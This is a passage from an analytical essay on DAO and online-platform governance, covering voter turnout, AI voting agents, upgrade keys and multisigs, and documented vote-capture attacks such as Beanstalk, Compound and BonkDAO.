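The December vote included a proposal to abolish voting. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage (2012) had argued that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing rules. A binding result needed votes from around 318 million of Facebook's roughly 1.06 billion active users, 475 times as many as voted. The day after voting closed, Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the changes would take effect at once.

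The 2009 vote also fell far short of the 30 percent threshold. But the voters had agreed with the company that time, and Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Raphael's *Facebook's Terms and the Future* reported that the company's general counsel said then that it would consider lowering the threshold. The threshold was still 30 percent three years later, when Facebook had some 800 million more users.

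An individual user's chance of changing the outcome, *p*, was practically zero. One vote among a billion would rarely matter anyway, and here it could matter only if hundreds of millions of other people also voted. Those who did vote must have had some other reason, such as wanting to protest.

Goldman (2012), in *Facebook Isn’t–and Shouldn’t Be–A Democracy*, called the 30 percent rule at least 30 times too high. But lowering the threshold to 1 percent would not have been enough, because it would still have required about 16 times the December turnout. Some users said they had never heard of the vote, or had found the notice in a spam folder after it closed. Schrage said the company had made substantial efforts to tell people through emails and news feeds. Better notice would surely have helped, but it is hard to believe it would have produced 318 million votes.

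### Does silence mean consent?

Nonvoters may be content, in which case low turnout is a sign that things are going well. Goldman explains the Facebook turnout by saying that users never wanted the site to be a democracy. Someone who likes a service and trusts the people running it has no reason to read policy documents, and can leave, or sell their tokens in a DAO, if that changes. On this view, the 88 percent of voters who said no in December 2012 were mostly people angry enough to bother. Opponents of a change are usually more motivated than everyone else, so the vote doesn't show that 88 percent of all users were opposed.

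Some evidence from DAOs supports this view. Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to a malicious proposal that few members had noticed. A prominent member raised the alarm, and many people voted it down at the last minute. Members can reasonably ignore routine business if somebody is watching and members can still act in time.

Low turnout doesn't show whether people are satisfied, uninformed, resigned or unable to vote. Many token holders cannot vote because their tokens are held in services that cannot register. Convex's customers chose to give up their votes in exchange for income. They consented to being governed by someone else, which is different from consenting to a particular decision. A Facebook user who objected to the new rules but understood the 30 percent turnout threshold would also not have voted.

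Silence is most convincing as consent when people know about the proposal, could easily stop it, and could leave without losing much. Under Facebook's rules, abstaining counted in the company's favor, whatever the user thought of the proposal. The company could have surveyed a random sample of nonvoters to learn what they thought.

### Remedies

Partial delegation would let a wallet split its votes among several delegates. An exchange could then pass votes on to its customers in proportion to what they own, much as stockbrokers now do for shareholders. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* recommends this for all DAOs. The evidence is one case. 0x, the only one of the 48 DAOs studied that lets a wallet split its votes, was also the only one where the researchers found delegated power less concentrated than direct voting power. Splitting votes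 would remove a barrier for people who want to vote, but it would not give others a reason to.

**Delegation hubs and paid delegates.** Some DAOs have built websites for comparing and choosing delegates. Hall and Miyazaki compared changes in participation after DAOs built these hubs with changes over the same period in DAOs that did not. Hubs significantly increased both delegation and voting, making them the best-supported remedy in this section, although participation stayed low. In an Andreessen Horowitz article with the same title as the study, Hall also recommends paying delegates who vote often and penalizing those who don't, which the study did not test. Pay would probably increase voting because it offsets *C* directly, but delegates could collect it without reading the proposals. Andreessen Horowitz is a major DAO voter, so it has an interest in these rules.

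Off-chain voting avoids the transaction fee charged for on-chain votes, which matters to someone whose vote is worth a fifth of a cent. Voters still need time to study the proposal, and Facebook's experience suggests that this is the larger obstacle, since its users could vote for free. Off-chain voting also gives voters less control, because someone then has to carry out the result.

**Random selection.** A DAO could draw a few hundred members by lot and pay them to study a question. In an evenly split panel of 500, each member has about a 1 in 28 chance of casting the deciding vote, so studying the question is worth the effort again. Developers have put questions about model behavior to citizen panels for similar reasons. A DAO would have difficulty deciding whom to draw. Giving each wallet an equal chance would give a person with a thousand wallets a thousand chances, while drawing by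 token would give large holders most of the seats. Checking identities would solve this, but at Goldfinch, a lending DAO that requires an identity check to vote, holders had registered only 0.43 percent of tokens. None of the DAO studies above tests selection by lot.

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving each member a personal AI model that votes for them. Rodrigues (2026) reports that these agents would handle thousands of routine decisions and flag critical ones for their owners, and that cryptography would hide how each person voted to discourage bribery. According to MEXC, an agent would infer its owner's preferences from their writing, conversations and direct statements, and ask them when it was unsure about something important.

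Unlike the other proposals, this one aims to reduce the effort of paying attention, *C*. If *C* is close to zero, voting makes sense even when *p* is tiny. Current models can read a governance proposal, but nobody has established whether they would vote as their owners would after thinking it through. *DAO-AI* (2025) evaluates an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, but that voter is a single system working from the proposal and the public discussion, so the evaluation cannot establish how well a personal agent represents one member. BeTrueCore's developers, who are building a rival voting system, accept Buterin's diagnosis in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* but want people to keep casting their own votes, in secret.

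Businesses that provide governance tools to DAOs have fared poorly so far. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that x23.ai, which offered AI summaries of proposals in 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025. Tally, which many members used to choose their delegates, closed in March 2026.

Agents would not change who owns the tokens. If ten holders have most of the votes, they still win at 100 percent turnout. Agents could also create a new kind of voting bloc. If thousands of members use agents that run on the same model, they may all get the same reading of every proposal, and whoever trains or hosts that model can shift all their votes at once. This would be especially awkward in a vote on an AI company's own rules if many voters' agents ran on that company's models.

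## Who can carry out, block or bypass a DAO's decision

After a proposal wins a vote, someone still has to confirm the result and make the change. In many DAOs, a small group can refuse to do so. In others, someone holds a key that lets them rewrite the software without a vote.

### From a passed vote to a change

Suppose the members of a lending DAO vote on-chain to cut a fee from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. The proposal they vote on already contains the code for the new fee. When voting closes, someone calls a function in the governance contract, the program that runs the DAO's votes. The function certifies the result and sends the proposal to a timelock, a contract that holds an approved change for a set period. When the period ends, someone calls another function and the new fee takes effect.

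In nearly all of the 24 on-chain DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, anyone can make those two calls, so no official can hold up the result by doing nothing. The delay lets people who dislike the change withdraw their money before it happens. Nine of the 24 DAOs have no delay, and the others wait one to three days.

The delay is also a last chance to cancel a proposal. At Aave, nine proposals have failed this way after certification. Canceling can be justified, since a sharp market move can make a proposal dangerous even if it was sensible a week earlier.

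All 24 off-chain DAOs vote on a platform called Snapshot. In 22 of them, a single transaction, usually sent by a multisig, both certifies and executes the result, so outsiders have no certified result to check before the change takes effect.

If *m* of a multisig's *n* signers must approve, any *m* of them can act and any *n* − *m* + 1 can block. With four of seven, it takes four signers to make a change and four to stop one. Raising the requirement to six of seven makes the account much harder to hijack, but then two signers can stop any change. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, requiring more approvals to guard against rogue signers also lets a smaller group block decisions.

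Besides refusing to carry out a decision, the signers of a multisig that holds the treasury can usually spend it without any vote, because the account checks only their signatures. Their reputation is mostly what restrains them, as they tend to be well-known members. SuperRare, a DAO for digital art, also elects its signers and verifies the candidates' identities, which would help if it ever had to take a signer to court.

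SuperRare and CoW Swap also use a method called optimistic certification. Anybody can report the result of an off-chain vote by putting up collateral. The result stands unless somebody objects, in which case the token holders of a different DAO decide who is right, and the loser forfeits the collateral. Members no longer have to trust their own signers to report the result honestly, but they have to trust the other DAO's token holders to settle disputes.

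In some Lido and Frax votes, a proposal passes unless enough token holders vote against it. Only certain trusted accounts can start such a vote. Few token holders vote, and not voting helps the proposal pass, so this transfers a lot of power to those accounts.

### Who can cancel a passed vote

Pahari and colleagues found that 38 of the 48 DAOs allow someone to cancel a proposal. These include all 24 off-chain DAOs, where the signers can cancel a proposal by not acting. Another 11 DAOs, all on-chain, give a veto to a named authority, typically a multisig. In three more on-chain DAOs, only the proposer can cancel. So in roughly seven out of ten DAOs, someone other than the proposer can stop a decision the members have approved. Pahari and colleagues chose the DAOs in May 2024, and some have probably changed their rules since.

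A canceled proposal at least leaves a public record, unlike a change that never reaches a vote because only trusted accounts can make proposals. Venus has such a record from September 2021, when its veto holder stopped a majority from taking over the treasury. Several other DAOs have appointed veto holders to defend against hostile votes.

A veto only lets its holder keep things as they are. Someone with a veto over the lending DAO could keep the fee at 0.3 percent but could not raise it to 1 percent or empty the treasury, both of which the holder of an upgrade key can do.

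### Code that someone can replace

*Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum website, explains that nobody can change a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but developers can change which contract runs when people use a service.

They usually do this with two contracts. Users send their requests to a proxy, which has a permanent address and keeps everyone's balances. The proxy also stores the address of a logic contract, which contains the rules. For each request, the proxy fetches the rules and applies them to its own records. To upgrade the service, developers publish a new logic contract and replace the stored address with that contract's address. *Not so immutable* (Salehi, Clark and Mannan, 2022) points out that users may not know they are dealing with a proxy. A chatbot is similar in that its web address stays the same when the company changes the model behind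 it.

In the fee example, the members have voted, the timelock has run out and the fee is now 0.1 percent. Someone with the upgrade key can still publish a new logic contract that charges 0.3 percent and ignores instructions from the governance contract, then point the proxy to it. Borrowers would then pay the old fee again, even though the blockchain still shows the correct result of the vote.

Whether a vote binds anyone therefore depends on which accounts can change that stored address. If only the DAO's timelock can, the members are in control. If a founder's key can too, the founder can undo any decision. Li, Yang and colleagues scanned 60 million contracts for *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) and found 15 without proper checks on who could upgrade them, so potentially anyone could have taken them over.

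Many admin powers are narrower than the power to replace all the code. An administrator may be able to set a fee, create tokens, freeze an account or swap out one component, such as the formula for interest rates. *Detecting Privileged Parties on Ethereum* (Fröwis and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of CryptoKitties, a game in which people collect and breed digital cats. Three accounts, labeled CEO, COO and CFO, could each halt the whole game and so freeze every cat, although the game's website promised that each cat was "100% owned by you". Fröwis and Böhme compare anyone who can update a token's contract to a bank, except that customers of a regulated bank have a better chance of legal redress.

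Even a contract with no admin keys depends on the network it runs on. Some networks process transactions separately and report the results to Ethereum through a bridge contract. Salehi and colleagues note that anyone who can upgrade the bridge can in effect change every contract on that network. Ethereum's own rules have also been overridden. After a thief exploited an early organization called The DAO in 2016, most of Ethereum's participants agreed to reverse the theft, and those who objected kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic.

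### How common retained keys are

Salehi and colleagues replayed Ethereum transactions from September 2020 to July 2021 to look for proxies, which are contracts that pass requests along unchanged. They found 1.4 million, but most were copies. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, gave every user a proxy. Grouping the copies left about 13,000 separate systems, of which 8,225 were upgradeable. The researchers then traced who could upgrade the 7,470 that used the most common design.

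*USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain*, a similar study from August 2026 by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, starts from 6,316 contracts on seven blockchains, taken from public lists of established services and tokens. It finds that 1,827 of them, or 29 percent, are upgradeable, and traces who controls 656.

| Who can replace the code | Salehi and colleagues, 2020–21 | Tesseract Academy, 2026 |
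|---|---|---|
| One private key | 48% | 20% |
| Multisig | 13% | 51% |
| Timelock | Not counted separately | 17% |
| Other, unidentified or given up | 39% | 12% |

The samples in the table are too different to show progress. Salehi and colleagues included every obscure project active on Ethereum, while Tesseract Academy looked at better-known ones and could not tell who controlled almost two-thirds of the upgradeable contracts it found. The older study's software also missed some multisigs and left them among the unidentified accounts.

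The categories also leave out details that affect who has control. Eight of Tesseract Academy's 335 multisigs need only one signature, which raises the share that one key can control to 21 percent. The timelock category doesn't show who can order a change, because a timelock only determines when the change happens. A single key may also be safer than it looks. USDC, a widely used digital dollar, has a different upgrade key on each of six blockchains, and each key appears to be controlled by a single account. Its issuer, Circle, very likely requires several employees to approve any use of those keys, but outsiders cannot check this. On a seventh blockchain, Solana, outsiders can see that creating or freezing USDC requires two of four signers.

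The standard function for naming a contract's owner doesn't reliably identify who can replace its code either. In 390 of the 656 contracts, it returned a different account. A proxy forwards this call to the logic contract like any other, so the function returns the logic contract's owner.

Estimates for contracts in general vary widely. In *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) examined all 50 million contracts on Ethereum as of September 2022. About 14 percent were proxies, and about a third of those were upgradeable, or less than 5 percent of all contracts. According to *Decentralization Paradox* (2022), nearly nine in ten Ethereum tokens have an administrator. Both figures can be right, because the lower one counts only replaceable code and is a share of all contracts, including millions of trivial ones, while the higher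 one covers tokens and includes administrators with lesser powers than replacing the code.

Control matters most in contracts that hold a lot of money. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) checked the 500 contracts with the most ether, Ethereum's own currency. At least 70 of them, with about 2.5 million ether, had recorded an upgrade, a new administrator or a change of owner. This is a rough test, and some of the 70 may be harmless, because a contract also records a change of owner when a founder hands control to a DAO or gives it up for good.

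Most of these powers go unused. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains, and developers had upgraded only about 10 percent of them. But an owner who has never changed the code can still do so. The risk is also concentrated. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) found that just 11 accounts had created half of all working contracts, and that 8 of the top 10 creators produced proxies that would be dangerous if someone took over the owner's account.

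None of these studies reports DAOs separately, so they don't show what share of DAOs have votes that an insider could bypass. They do show that retained keys are common enough that members should check for one before relying on a vote.

### Arbitrum: a vote on tokens that had already moved

A key holder can also act before members vote. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for lower fees than Ethereum, launched its DAO in March 2023. The first proposal was to approve the organization's basic setup and allocate 750 million tokens, worth about $1 billion at the time, to the Arbitrum Foundation, which would run day-to-day affairs.

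While the vote was under way, members noticed that the foundation already had the tokens and had started using them. It had lent 40 million tokens to a trading firm and set aside another 10 million to sell for cash to cover its costs. The foundation said on the forum that the vote was meant to ratify decisions it had already made. Members had thought they were being asked for permission, and more than 70 percent of the votes went against the proposal.

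Their rejection did not return any tokens, but the foundation made some concessions. It split the proposal into separate votes, offered to lock the remaining 700 million tokens and release them over four years, and published a budget. Members approved the new terms in April. They also voted down a proposal to send the 700 million back to the treasury, so the foundation kept the tokens, though it got permission only after it had taken them.

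The vote won members real concessions, but it did so because the foundation chose to respond when it could have kept spending. The foundation presumably didn't want to begin by alienating the people whose tokens gave its network a market value.

### Aave: property that no contract controls

Aave's members have much more formal power. They control the lending software and a treasury that took in $140 million in 2025. But Aave Labs, the company that developed the software, controlled Aave's brand and website. In December 2025 a proposal was made for token holders to take over the brand, the naming rights and related assets through a legal entity under the DAO's control. The proposal's text on Goverland, a site that publishes DAO proposals, cites complaints that the brand was enabling "private monetisation" and supporting products over which the DAO had no practical say.

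The members debated this in a forum thread, *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*. One opponent wrote that "Token ownership means whatever the Aave smart contracts say it means". On this view, members owned an extremely profitable lending system but had no claim on a website that someone else had built. This fits Grossman and Hart's argument that the owner of an asset keeps whatever rights a contract leaves out. Supporters could answer that the DAO had helped to pay for Aave Labs' work. The opponent acknowledged this and wanted the two sides to negotiate a settlement.

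Another opponent in the thread called the proposal an "empty payload vote", meaning it contained no code to execute. This was the more serious practical objection, because a smart contract cannot transfer a trademark or a domain name. If the members had voted yes, Aave Labs would still have had to sign the assets over, or a court would have had to force it to.

The two sides also did not start on equal terms. According to a post in the same thread, Aave Labs itself put the proposal to an off-chain vote on December 22. Snapshot counted the tokens each member held when Aave Labs created the vote, so members with tokens on an exchange could not withdraw them in time unless they knew about the vote beforehand. Aave's on-chain votes count tokens when voting starts, which gives people some warning.

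The proposal lost, with 55.3 percent of the votes against it, 41.2 percent abstaining and 3.5 percent in favor, according to Coinspeaker's *Aave Community Pushes Back on Brand Control Proposal*. Excluding abstentions, 94 percent voted no.

Not all of that 94 percent necessarily thought Aave Labs should own the brand. Many investors complained about a rushed vote just before the holidays, and the large number of abstentions suggests discomfort with the process. After the vote, one supporter asked for a new proposal, made with the original author's consent, under which a DAO-controlled entity would own the assets and delegate their daily management. Aave Labs admitted in a reply that it had explained its relationship with token holders poorly and promised to make their shared economic interests clearer. The vote did not change who held the brand and the website.

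### Why DAOs keep keys anyway

The best argument for an admin key is speed. A DAO with a two-day notice period, a three-day vote and a two-day timelock needs a week to fix a bug that a thief could exploit in minutes. Putting the fix to a vote may also reveal the bug to thieves. Salehi and colleagues criticize single keys but accept that they offer the fastest response to an emergency.

In November 2025 thieves took more than $100 million in assets from Balancer, including tokens issued by another DAO, StakeWise. StakeWise's emergency multisig recovered about $19 million of its tokens from the thieves' account within a day, which no ordinary vote could have done. But the multisig's signers could presumably take a user's tokens in the same way, so users have to trust them not to.

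A key that controls upgrades can also be used to steal. Bent Finance, an investment service, let one key control its upgrades. Someone used that key to install new code, moved about $12 million to another account and then restored a clean version to hide the theft. Salehi and colleagues could not establish whether the culprit was a hacker or an insider. The two look identical on a blockchain because the signature is valid either way.

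Bent Finance was one of many projects where privileged accounts were misused. Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler (2023), in *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, cite an estimate by the security firm CertiK that such misuse cost users $1.3 billion in 44 hacks in 2021.

Requiring several signatures should help a great deal when thefts of the keys are independent, but they rarely are. If a thief independently has a 1 percent chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least four out of seven is about one in three million. In March 2022 hackers stole $625 million from Ronin, the network behind the game Axie Infinity, where withdrawals needed five of nine signatures. The game's developer had four of the keys. The Axie DAO had earlier allowed the developer to sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission, so breaking into that one company was enough to get all five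 signatures.

Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 without stealing its signers' keys. They tampered with the web page where the signers approved transactions, so that the signers thought they were making a routine transfer when they were replacing the logic contract of their own multisig. This gave the hackers control of everything in it. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft. More signers would have helped only if at least one had checked the transaction another way.

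These losses are far larger than the StakeWise rescue, but a few famous cases can't show whether keys do more harm than good. Nobody can count the thefts that quick repairs prevented, and if upgrades had been impossible, people exploiting bugs might have taken some of the same money.

A DAO can reduce the danger by giving its keys less power. *SoK* (2025), a review of thefts from bridges between blockchains, notes that the damage from a stolen admin key depends on what the administrator is allowed to do. Someone who steals a key that can only pause a service can shut it down for a while, but cannot rewrite the rules or take the deposits. Elections also help. Nine of the 12 people on Arbitrum's Security Council can together change the network's code immediately in an emergency, but Arbitrum's members choose the council and can replace people on it at regular elections.

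Many financial services on Ethereum call their emergency key holders guardians, but users can't tell from the name what powers they have. Some guardians can only pause the service. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* notes that others can freeze users' funds or install new code without waiting for the timelock.

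## How DAO votes have been captured

DAOs appoint guardians partly because outsiders have won votes and used them to empty treasuries. In *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents on four blockchains. Of the 28 incidents, 14 involved someone gaining control of a large number of tokens, nine exploited faulty code, nine exploited the way people read and vote on proposals, and four involved bribes. Eight incidents combined several methods. Professional security audits look mainly for faulty code, so they would have missed most of the incidents that didn't involve it.

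Attackers often rely on nobody paying attention. At Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months, an attacker made more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would react. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a withdrawal of the DAO's funds in another proposal, which passed unopposed in October 2023.

Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and judged that better voting rules could have prevented 16 of them, which they call governance attacks. Six of these exploited a bug in the contract that runs the votes. In the other ten, the attacker tried to win the vote by acquiring tokens, and five of those attempts failed. Pahari and colleagues credit oversight for all five failures, writing that a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But the attack on Yuan Finance succeeded when its veto holder did not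 cancel the malicious proposal.

The survey's account of Indexed Finance doesn't fit this explanation. After members narrowly voted down the first attack in November 2023, a second attacker bought more tokens than the opponents could match. But members were already voting on a proposal to send the funds to a contract that nobody controlled, where they would be lost forever, and the attacker had bought too late to vote on it. Likely to get nothing, the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Members then gave control of the funds to a multisig run by former contributors.

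### What it costs to capture a vote

Suppose other holders cast *A* votes against a proposal and the quorum is *Q*. To pass it alone, an attacker needs

*n* = max(*Q*, *A* + 1)

tokens. The attack pays if

*V* > *nPλ* + *b*,

where *V* is the value of the prize, *P* is the price of a token, *λ* is the share of the purchase price that the attacker expects to lose on resale, and *b* is the cost of any borrowing.

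In this example, a DAO has 10 million tokens at $10 each and a quorum of 4 percent. The attacker buys every token needed to win the vote and expects to resell them at half price. Turnout is the share of all tokens that other holders vote with, and all of those votes go against the attacker.

| Turnout | Tokens needed | Purchase cost | The prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400,000 | $4 million | $2 million |
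| 5% | 500,001 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 40% | 4,000,001 | $40 million | $20 million |

The last row probably understates the cost, because anyone buying 40 percent of a token's supply would drive up the price. The row for 5 percent is more realistic, because an average of 5 percent of all tokens took part in recent votes in the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in March 2024.

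Borrowing can make an attack much cheaper. A borrower returns the same number of tokens whatever happens to their price, so *λ* is zero. At 10 percent interest a year, borrowing $5 million worth of tokens for a week costs about $10,000. The borrower must post collateral but gets it back after returning the tokens.

If votes set the rules for an AI model, the prize can be a change in those rules, and *V* is what that change is worth to the bidder. That may have little to do with the price of the tokens.

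When an attacker is after a DAO's money, much of it may be in the DAO's own token, which is likely to crash after an attack. An attacker who buys *n* tokens and takes another *m* from the treasury breaks even when the price falls by a fraction *m*/(*m* + *n*).

BonkDAO, which governs the BONK token, lost its treasury to a captured vote in July 2026. According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the quorum was 1 percent of the supply, or about 880 billion tokens. The attacker bought and borrowed about 882 billion for roughly $4.4 million. Only 0.7 billion votes went against the proposal, so the quorum was the only real obstacle. The proposal moved 4,426 billion BONK, worth about $21.2 million, to the attacker in the same transaction that closed the vote. Even if the attacker had bought all 882 billion tokens, BONK's price could have fallen by 83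 percent before the attack lost money. Unlock Blockchain reports that seven wallets voted and more than 18,000 eligible members did not.

The attacker still had to sell the tokens. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) reports that only about $188,000 worth moved to an exchange, while the rest went to a multisig linked to the attacker. BonkDAO had alerted the police and identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes. *V* should therefore be the amount an attacker can cash in, which may be far less than the amount they take.

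Declining projects are especially exposed, because the price of their tokens can collapse while users' money stays in their contracts. Neutron, a blockchain that went into maintenance mode in June 2026, is an extreme case. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how someone spent $20,200 on tokens that September and won control of two applications holding $9.5 million. In June of that year, an attacker cheaply acquired more than half the votes in a small project called Token of Power, created 10 billion new tokens and drained $1.58 million from a trading pool, according to BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes*.

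### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

The attack on Beanstalk, a stablecoin issuer, used a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no collateral. The borrower can therefore hold an enormous sum for the length of the transaction, which was long enough to carry out the attack.

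Beanstalk's emergency procedure could put a proposal into effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. Newly acquired tokens carried votes immediately. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proposal referred to a contract the attacker had not yet published, so nobody could read the code.

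A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to get roughly 80 percent of the votes. In the same transaction, the attacker published the hidden contract, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. The attack did about $182 million of damage and earned the attacker around $76 million. The attacker held the tokens too briefly for their price to matter, so the attack cost little more than the loan fee.

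A DAO can easily keep flash-loaned tokens out of a vote by counting only the tokens that each member held before voting began. The borrower has to repay the loan within one transaction, so the tokens are returned before they can count in a later vote. Beanstalk also added a multisig, so that people would have to approve actions that the code had previously carried out automatically.

### Compound: a win in the last 34 minutes

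Counting tokens in advance doesn't stop someone who is willing to buy them and wait. In May 2024, a large token holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed that Compound invest 92,000 of its COMP tokens in their own product, goldCOMP. The plan was unpopular because a multisig run by the Golden Boys would control the tokens. An analyst at OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, found about 325,000 tokens that had followed a similar route from the exchange Bybit to new addresses, which was 75,000 short of a quorum.

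The proposal failed, and so did a second in July. In their post-mortem, *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that the second was bait to find out how many votes the opponents could raise.

The third proposal was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. With 34 minutes left, it had fewer than 119,000 votes in favor. Another 563,591 then brought the total to 682,191. According to Haig, in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*, it passed on July 28 with 51.84 percent of the vote, a margin of fewer than 50,000 votes.

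Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 addresses. Over the previous four months, these addresses had received about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges. They had also borrowed 118,089 from Compound's own lending service and used them to vote against the wishes of many Compound members. The total was about twice what critics on the forum had suspected. In March, Feichtinger and colleagues had found that the COMP for sale on Uniswap amounted to only 15 percent of the usual vote. They warned that this figure left out centralized exchanges, where the group got most of its tokens.

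Pahari and colleagues think two victories made the opponents complacent, and say each new proposal drew fewer votes against it. But alextnetto.eth and colleagues count about 50,000 more votes against the third proposal than against the second. If they are right, the opponents did turn out but could not see how many votes were still to come.

Winning would also have made the next vote easier to win. The post-mortem estimates that receiving the treasury's tokens would have raised the group's share of all COMP from 6 to 11 percent, because its multisig could choose who voted with those tokens.

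Compound's two-day timelock gave the opponents time to respond. An hour after the vote, a delegate proposed removing the existing voting system's control of the timelock. The contract would count members' tokens for this proposal just before the 499,000 COMP could move, so Humpy's group could not use those tokens to defeat it.

The two sides settled instead. According to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024), Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a product that would pay 30 percent of Compound's reserves each year to people who staked COMP. Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* described a weaker promise, in which the DAO would only consider such a product, and noted that the DAO had already planned one. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* later stated incorrectly that Compound had introduced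 fee sharing. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure filing from August 2026, states that the product has never launched.

Compound kept the money in its treasury, and Humpy gave up a valid victory for a promise that Compound still had not fulfilled two years later. But members could not have counted on this outcome, because it depended on a proposer who was willing to bargain.

### Buying and renting votes

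Humpy's group bought or borrowed tokens, but an attacker can also bribe holders for their votes without acquiring their tokens, and small holders have little reason to refuse. Suppose an attack would halve the value of a member's $1,000 of tokens, and the member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the vote. Selling that vote costs the member an expected 5 cents, so even a $1 bribe is a good deal. If everyone reasons this way, the attack succeeds and each of them loses $500. This explains the link between decentralization and bribery that Fábrega and colleagues proved.

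Delegates may be cheaper still to bribe per vote, because they can vote with far more tokens than they own and so lose little if the token's price collapses. The main restraints on them are their reputation and the possibility of prosecution, and neither works well on a delegate nobody can identify.

A vote-rental market makes such deals routine. On Paladin Lending, token holders pool their tokens and earn fees from people who want the votes. The service moves the rented tokens into a separate contract, which assigns their votes to the customer. The customer never receives the tokens, so needs no collateral. When the fee runs out, the owner gets the tokens back, whatever their price is by then. Feichtinger and colleagues found in 2024 that the pools were too small to support an attack on their own.

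Paladin's records are public, but researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes secretly. Nobody knew of an active one in 2024, but because Dark DAOs are designed to avoid detection, this is weak evidence that none existed.

Most of the recent evidence concerns tokens that were bought or borrowed, not rented. BonkDAO's attacker described the proposal as a reward for "YES voters", which looks like an open offer to pay for votes, but only six wallets outside the attacker's control took part. At Neutron, a buyer had little need to rent tokens because enough to win the vote could be bought for $20,200.

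Compound also separated votes from ownership, but to guard against capture. In August 2024 it assigned the votes of 300,000 treasury tokens to selected delegates. Critics tried to recall those votes in 2025, arguing that power should go to people who risk their own money. According to DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025), almost 70 percent of the votes went against the recall, and delegates who held the assigned votes were among those opposing it. One delegate defended the arrangement as a "bulwark against DAO capture". It is an obstacle to anyone attempting what Humpy did, but it also lets the delegates help decide whether they keep their assigned votes.

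### When buying votes is an attack

Humpy denied attacking anything and described goldCOMP as an ordinary investment proposal. This defense has some merit. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group bought its tokens on the open market, where anyone else could have bought them. Such tokens are valuable partly because they carry votes, and a DAO that objects whenever a newcomer buys enough votes to win doesn't really have token voting. If a DAO is badly run, somebody who buys a majority and replaces its managers may be doing the other holders a favor, as in a company takeover.

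Feichtinger and colleagues call it an attack when some token holders use their majority to take everyone's assets for themselves. By that definition, what happened at BonkDAO was clearly an attack, even though every step followed the DAO's rules. At DigixDAO, by contrast, token holders voted to close the organization and divide its treasury among themselves in proportion to their tokens. Even holders who voted no got their share, so the system worked as designed.

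Compound is harder to classify. The group offered a return to everyone who held goldCOMP, including the DAO. But the DAO could get its tokens back only if the Golden Boys' multisig agreed, and until then the group would have controlled the tokens' votes. That gave a narrow majority private control over common property, which is enough to count as an attack. The same investment would not have been an attack if the DAO had chosen the multisig.

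Whether a vote was captured depends on the proposer's honesty as well as on who benefits. Beanstalk's members could not consent to the contract because they had no way of reading it. Tornado Cash's members approved the proposal that led to their loss in May 2023, but its author had copied an earlier, harmless proposal and added a function for replacing the code after the vote.

A contract that only counts votes will carry out any proposal that wins a majority, whether it is a fair dissolution or a theft. To stop thefts, a DAO must either let somebody judge which proposals are thefts or make every proposal harder to pass.

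### What the defenses cost

Raising the quorum makes every proposal harder to pass. QuillAudits recommends setting it high enough that buying the tokens to meet it costs more than the treasury is worth. For BonkDAO, that would have meant a quorum of about 4.8 percent. With average turnout around 5 percent, a quorum that high would also block many honest proposals.

Locking tokens raises *λ*, because the attacker has to hold them while the price falls. The DAOs with staking described earlier avoided buy-vote-and-sell attacks, but three ended up with a single majority voter. Giving extra weight to long-held tokens has a similar drawback. Wango and colleagues note that it can entrench old holders whose interests have drifted from the DAO's, and that it does little for a new DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long.

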